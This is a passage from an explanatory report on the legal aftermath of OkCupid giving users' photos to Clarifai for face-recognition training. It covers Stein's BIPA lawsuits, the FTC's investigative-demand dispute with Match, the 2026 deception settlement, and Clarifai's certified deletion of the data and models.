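This looks like Clarifai's strongest defence, but courts in similar cases have reached different results, partly because they ruled at different stages. Cahoy reports that the court in the Clearview litigation declined to dismiss the claims on this ground because the arguments depended too much on facts to settle so early. Clearview also had much more Illinois business than Clarifai. But *Year-End BIPA Review* (Yovanic, Argentine and Jay, 2023) lists among the previous year's victories for defendants a ruling that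 a business is not liable unless it is shown to have acquired biometric data in Illinois. Stein might well have survived a motion to dismiss and then lost once Clarifai produced evidence of where it had scanned the photos.

Clarifai's remaining argument was that applying BIPA to it would violate the US Constitution, which limits a state's power to burden or control business in other states. This argument depends on many of the same facts as the one about BIPA's reach, and the Clearview court did not accept it at the outset either.

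### Whether Stein sued too late

Stein may also have sued too late, an issue Ellis likewise had no reason to consider. BIPA sets no deadline for lawsuits, but the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023) that plaintiffs have five years. Stein first filed on 13 February 2020, more than five years after Clarifai asked for the photos in September 2014.

The limitations period would start when Clarifai scanned the photographs, not when it received them, and neither Stein's complaint nor Ellis's opinion gives a date for the scanning. If Clarifai was still computing templates after February 2015, each new collection would be a new claim under *Cothron*. Clarifai could object that the 2024 amendment makes repeated collection "a single violation", which began with the first scan. But *Clay* treated the amendment as a change to damages only, which suggests that it did not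 change when claims arise.

Stein also argued in her complaint that users could not have known about the scans until the New York Times reported on the photos in July 2019. Courts sometimes delay the start of a time limit for this reason. That might have saved her own claim, but not the class, which she had limited to people whose scans Clarifai obtained within five years of the filing. If Clarifai had finished scanning in 2014, nobody would have qualified.

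### The second lawsuit, in Delaware

Stein sued again on 10 March 2022, almost a year after the dismissal, this time in federal court in Delaware. Clarifai is incorporated there, so it cannot dispute the court's jurisdiction over it. The case, No. 1:22-cv-00314, was assigned to Judge Maryellen Noreika.

The new complaint made largely the same claims but addressed weak points in the old one. According to Top Class Actions' *OKCupid User Class Action Alleges Clarifai Unlawfully Collects, Stores Biometric Data*, Stein now emphasised that her OkCupid profile had identified her as a Chicago resident. This would help her argue that Clarifai could have known it was using the face of someone in Illinois. She also widened the class to include residents whose data Clarifai had used or profited from since 13 February 2015, which would cover people whose faces it had scanned earlier.

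That date is exactly five years before her first lawsuit, so she was evidently asking the court to measure the time limit from 2020. Illinois gives plaintiffs a year to refile after a federal court dismisses a case for lack of jurisdiction, which probably explains why she filed when she did.

What happened next is unclear. Law360's *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* (2022) lists the filing and no later coverage, and searches turn up no ruling or settlement. The case may have ended with little publicity. Before a judge certifies a class, a plaintiff can usually settle her own claim without the court's approval, and the only public record may be a short notice of dismissal on the docket.

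## The federal case against OkCupid and the deletion of the photos and models

The FTC began its own inquiry soon after Stein filed her first lawsuit. On 19 March 2020, five weeks after that filing, it sent OkCupid's parent, Match Group, a civil investigative demand, which is a court-enforceable order to hand over documents or information. According to Match Group's 2025 annual report, the demand covered both OkCupid's conduct in 2014 and the company's public statements about it in 2019. The FTC did not file a complaint for another six years, and a dispute over documents took up most of that time.

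### The fight over Match's documents

Biometric Update reported that Match refused to hand over 136 documents, citing attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine. The privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and the doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. National Law Review's *Could there be Trouble in Paradise for Match Group, Inc.?* (2022) quotes the FTC's objection that Match was withholding "nearly every responsive internal communication".

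Match's corporate structure may explain why lawyers appeared in so many of the messages. According to the FTC, Humor Rainbow employs no lawyers, and another Match subsidiary supplied its legal support and communications staff. People drafting an answer to the New York Times could easily have copied in a lawyer. Copying in a lawyer doesn't by itself make a discussion of press strategy privileged, but someone has to review the messages to separate legal advice from public relations.

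The FTC cannot enforce such a demand itself, so on 26 May 2022 it asked the federal court in Washington to order Match to comply. The FTC rarely has to do this. Its *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2025) counts 132 court cases, and only four of them were disputes over subpoenas or investigative demands.

Bloomberg Law reported the petition on 2 June 2022 in *Match Faces Probe Over Dating Photos’ Alleged Use in Database* (2022). The same day, Match filed an emergency motion to seal the case. It also wanted the court to withdraw the FTC's petition from public view so that Match could contest the privilege question under a pseudonym. Within days, Judge Richard Leon refused to seal the whole docket. He kept the petition and a redacted version of the FTC's supporting memo public, but let Match's filings stay sealed for the time being. Match tried again on 21 June.

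A magistrate judge rejected the renewed request in 2023, according to Mealey's *Match Group's Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023). The judge also refused to let Match collect evidence about why the FTC was pursuing it, finding that Match had not shown that the FTC had improper motives.

Neither ruling decided whether Match had to produce the documents. The court decided that on 20 June 2025, when it granted the FTC's petition in part and denied it in part. The FTC's 2026 announcement calls this "successful enforcement", though the court granted only part of the petition. It is unclear which documents Match had to produce. The complaint describes executives across the companies preparing the statement to the Times, a detail that may well have come from those documents.

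In its annual report for 2025, Match still promised to "defend vigorously" against any allegations. But on 23 February 2026, eight months after the ruling, its chief legal officer signed a settlement on behalf of the two companies the FTC was about to sue.

### A broken promise, not a biometric violation

The FTC filed its complaint and the proposed settlement together on 30 March 2026, in federal court in Dallas. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes the case as the agency's first privacy action under Section 5 of the FTC Act since Andrew Ferguson became chair. Section 5 is the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

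The complaint's single count alleges that Humor Rainbow deceived users by breaking the promise in its privacy policy. A false statement is deceptive under Section 5 if it is material, meaning likely to affect consumers' decisions. People deciding whether to upload photos to a dating site would plausibly care who else receives them.

The complaint does not allege a violation of biometric privacy law. The FTC does not enforce BIPA, and there is no federal equivalent. The FTC could have brought the same case if Humor Rainbow had given the photos to an advertising agency.

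The FTC could also have called the sharing unfair, but it would then have had to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. That would have raised the harder question of whether training a face model on someone's picture injures that person. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* interprets the choice to allege deception instead as a deliberate turn away from the Biden-era FTC, which had tried to broaden what counts as unfair.

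The FTC's choice of legal theory also helps explain why Clarifai is not a defendant, since Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users that it could have broken. The FTC could conceivably have brought an unfairness claim against Clarifai for taking and using the photos, but it has not publicly explained why it did not. Its announcement of the settlement does not name Clarifai.

According to the FTC, the second defendant, Match Group Americas, took over shared services such as legal support from another Match subsidiary by May 2024, almost ten years after the transfer. The FTC seeks to hold it liable by alleging that the Match companies and Humor Rainbow operated as a "common enterprise", with the same offices, officers and staff. Courts can hold each member of such an enterprise responsible for what the others did.

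The announcement says that Match and OkCupid tried to obstruct the FTC's investigation, whereas the complaint alleges only that they concealed and denied the sharing. Withholding documents under a claim of privilege is not obstruction in itself, and the court sided with Match at least in part.

### What the settlement requires

The stipulated order permanently bars the two companies from misrepresenting three things about OkCupid: the extent to which they collect, use, disclose, delete or protect personal information, including photos and videos; their reasons for doing so; and what the site's privacy controls do. The companies neither admit nor deny the allegations.

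Most of the other terms help the FTC check compliance:

- For 10 years, the companies must give a copy of the order to their directors, officers and the managers responsible for OkCupid's privacy statements, and collect signed receipts.
- Each company must file a sworn compliance report after one year. For 10 years it must also report changes in its corporate structure within 14 days.
- For 10 years, they must keep records of OkCupid's revenue, of privacy complaints and of their own compliance, holding each record for five years.
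- The FTC may demand further sworn reports, interview willing employees and pose as a customer.

The order expires 20 years after the judge enters it. Some of its duties last 10 years, but the only routine report is due after the first year.

The order covers only OkCupid and any dating site that succeeds it. Match runs about forty-five dating platforms, and the complaint quotes a privacy promise from match.com's home page, but the order does not apply to match.com, Tinder or Hinge.

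The order also does not forbid another transfer like the one in 2014. OkCupid could give millions of photos to an AI company without breaking the order if its privacy policy accurately disclosed that it might, though state privacy laws could still prevent the transfer. This is a general limit of deception law, because a company can comply by promising less. ArentFox Schiff advises clients to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are sure that the statement is true and will remain so.

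The order also imposes no fine and does not require anyone to pay compensation, tell the affected users or delete anything. Venable adds that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy settlements, the order does not require a continuing compliance programme.

### Why the FTC could not impose a fine

The FTC can seek civil penalties mainly when a company breaks an existing FTC order, a formal FTC rule or a statute that provides for them. A first breach of Section 5's general ban does not qualify. Reuters and PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) both report that the FTC had no authority to fine the companies for these violations.

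The FTC could not obtain compensation for users for a different reason. It sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. For decades it also used that section to recover money for consumers, until the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section does not allow this. The ruling came thirteen months after the FTC's first demand to Match. Even under the old practice, a court would have struggled to calculate an award, because users had not paid for the photos to stay private and Clarifai had paid nothing for them.

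Match's other recent case with the FTC shows how much the choice of statute matters. In 2019 the FTC sued over how Match.com advertised and cancelled subscriptions. The *Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas records that the case also relied on Section 19 of the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, both of which can lead to payments. Match agreed to pay $14 million, according to the FTC.

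Misleading users about their privacy was already illegal, so the OkCupid order would mainly add the risk of financial penalties for future violations. Breaking a court order is contempt, for which a judge can impose financial sanctions. MLex's *OkCupid settles with US FTC over claims it shares users' data* (2026) notes that OkCupid could face monetary penalties if it offends again.

### Whether the judge has signed

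In the FTC's *Joint Motion to Enter Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the two sides asked the court to approve the settlement. The copy they filed has a blank line for the judge's signature. Until a judge signs, the order binds nobody and the 10-year and 20-year periods do not start.

It is unclear whether a judge has approved the settlement. When checked in June, the case's entry in Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, showed no event after 30 March. The FTC lists the case as "Pending", but this is weak evidence because it lists the Match.com case the same way after settling it. Judges usually approve unopposed settlements of this kind.

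### Clarifai's deletion and what outsiders can check

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026, eight days after the settlement was filed, that it had deleted the photo data. Reuters saw the certification. Representative Lori Trahan's office said Clarifai told her staff on 16 April that it had also deleted any models built from the photos and had never passed the data to anyone else.

The assurance that the models were deleted appears weaker than the one about the data. Reuters describes the certification to the FTC as covering the data, and attributes the statement about the models to Trahan's office. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime, but the same law covers fewer statements to Congress, mainly those made in official investigations, and may not cover an answer to one member's office.

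Outsiders can verify little about the deletion. They know that a certification exists, but Clarifai has published no list of the deleted models and no independent audit. A proper audit would start with Clarifai's training records, to see which models had used the OkCupid photos. The auditor would then look for copies in backups, on customers' own servers and among later models built from the old ones. Researchers can estimate the probability that a particular photo was in a model's training set, but only if they have access to a model that still exists.

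The deletion may also have had little effect on Clarifai. A face model from the years after 2014 would be badly out of date by 2026, and the company had probably replaced it long before.

### How earlier model deletion orders differed

Model deletion means destroying both improperly obtained data and the models trained on it. The argument for it is that a company required to give up only the photos would keep the models it wanted them for.

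The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 the operator of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the federal children's privacy law allows.

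The most useful comparison is Everalbum, which had to delete its models even though it paid no fine. OkCupid paid none for much the same reason, so the limits on the FTC's power to impose penalties do not explain why the OkCupid order does not require deletion.

A better explanation is that Everalbum had trained the models itself, while OkCupid had only supplied the photos. A court generally cannot order a company to destroy its property unless that company is a party to the case. To get a binding order, the FTC would have had to sue Clarifai or persuade it to join the settlement.

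The FTC could have acted less directly by using the OkCupid order to make Humor Rainbow ask Clarifai to delete the photos and the algorithms developed from them. Its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in stores, required the chain to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Humor Rainbow had no contract it could use to enforce such a request, but a formal request would at least have left a public record of what Clarifai was supposed to destroy.

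The FTC received a certification anyway, and Clarifai addressed it to the agency, which suggests that somebody there had asked for one. The result may be close to what an order would have achieved, but if the certification proves false, the FTC cannot ask a judge to hold Clarifai in contempt of the OkCupid order and would have to start a new case.

### The argument over the settlement

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, welcomed the deletion but said the FTC "should have never settled for less". She blamed a "partisan FTC". The commission had approved the case 2–0, a year after President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, so the unanimous vote is little evidence of support across the parties. FTC spokesman Joe Simonson called the issue "completely baseless" and said Democrats had manufactured it.

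Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave a more substantive defence, saying the agency enforces the privacy promises companies make, "even if that means we have to enforce our Civil Investigative Demands in court". The FTC did persist for six years, under administrations of both parties, against a company that tried to keep the dispute secret.

The FTC also had reason to settle because it could have lost at trial. Section 13(b) applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the transfer was more than eleven years old. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC case because it rested on conduct that had ended years earlier. That decision does not bind courts in Texas, but Match could have cited it. The FTC would have answered that the concealment continued long after 2014.

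The FTC could not have won the money the critics are asking for, but they have a stronger case that users should have been notified. A court can order a company to inform its customers as part of an injunction, and many earlier FTC privacy settlements included this requirement. OkCupid could have told users at little expense, at least those whose email addresses still worked. A person who had an OkCupid profile in 2014 still has no official way to learn whether Clarifai received her pictures.

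That also makes private lawsuits difficult. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, so a user would need a claim under state law. The time limits for suing over a 2014 transfer have probably run out, unless a court counts from the date when the user could have discovered it. The settlement contains no admission that the user could rely on. Searches found no new private suit over the photos since April 2026, and no further action by the FTC or a state.

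The deletion may have made such a suit even harder. With Clarifai's copies gone, OkCupid's own records, if it kept any, may be the only way to establish whose photos it handed over. The deletion also weakly suggests that Stein's Delaware case had already ended, because a company normally has to preserve evidence for a pending lawsuit.
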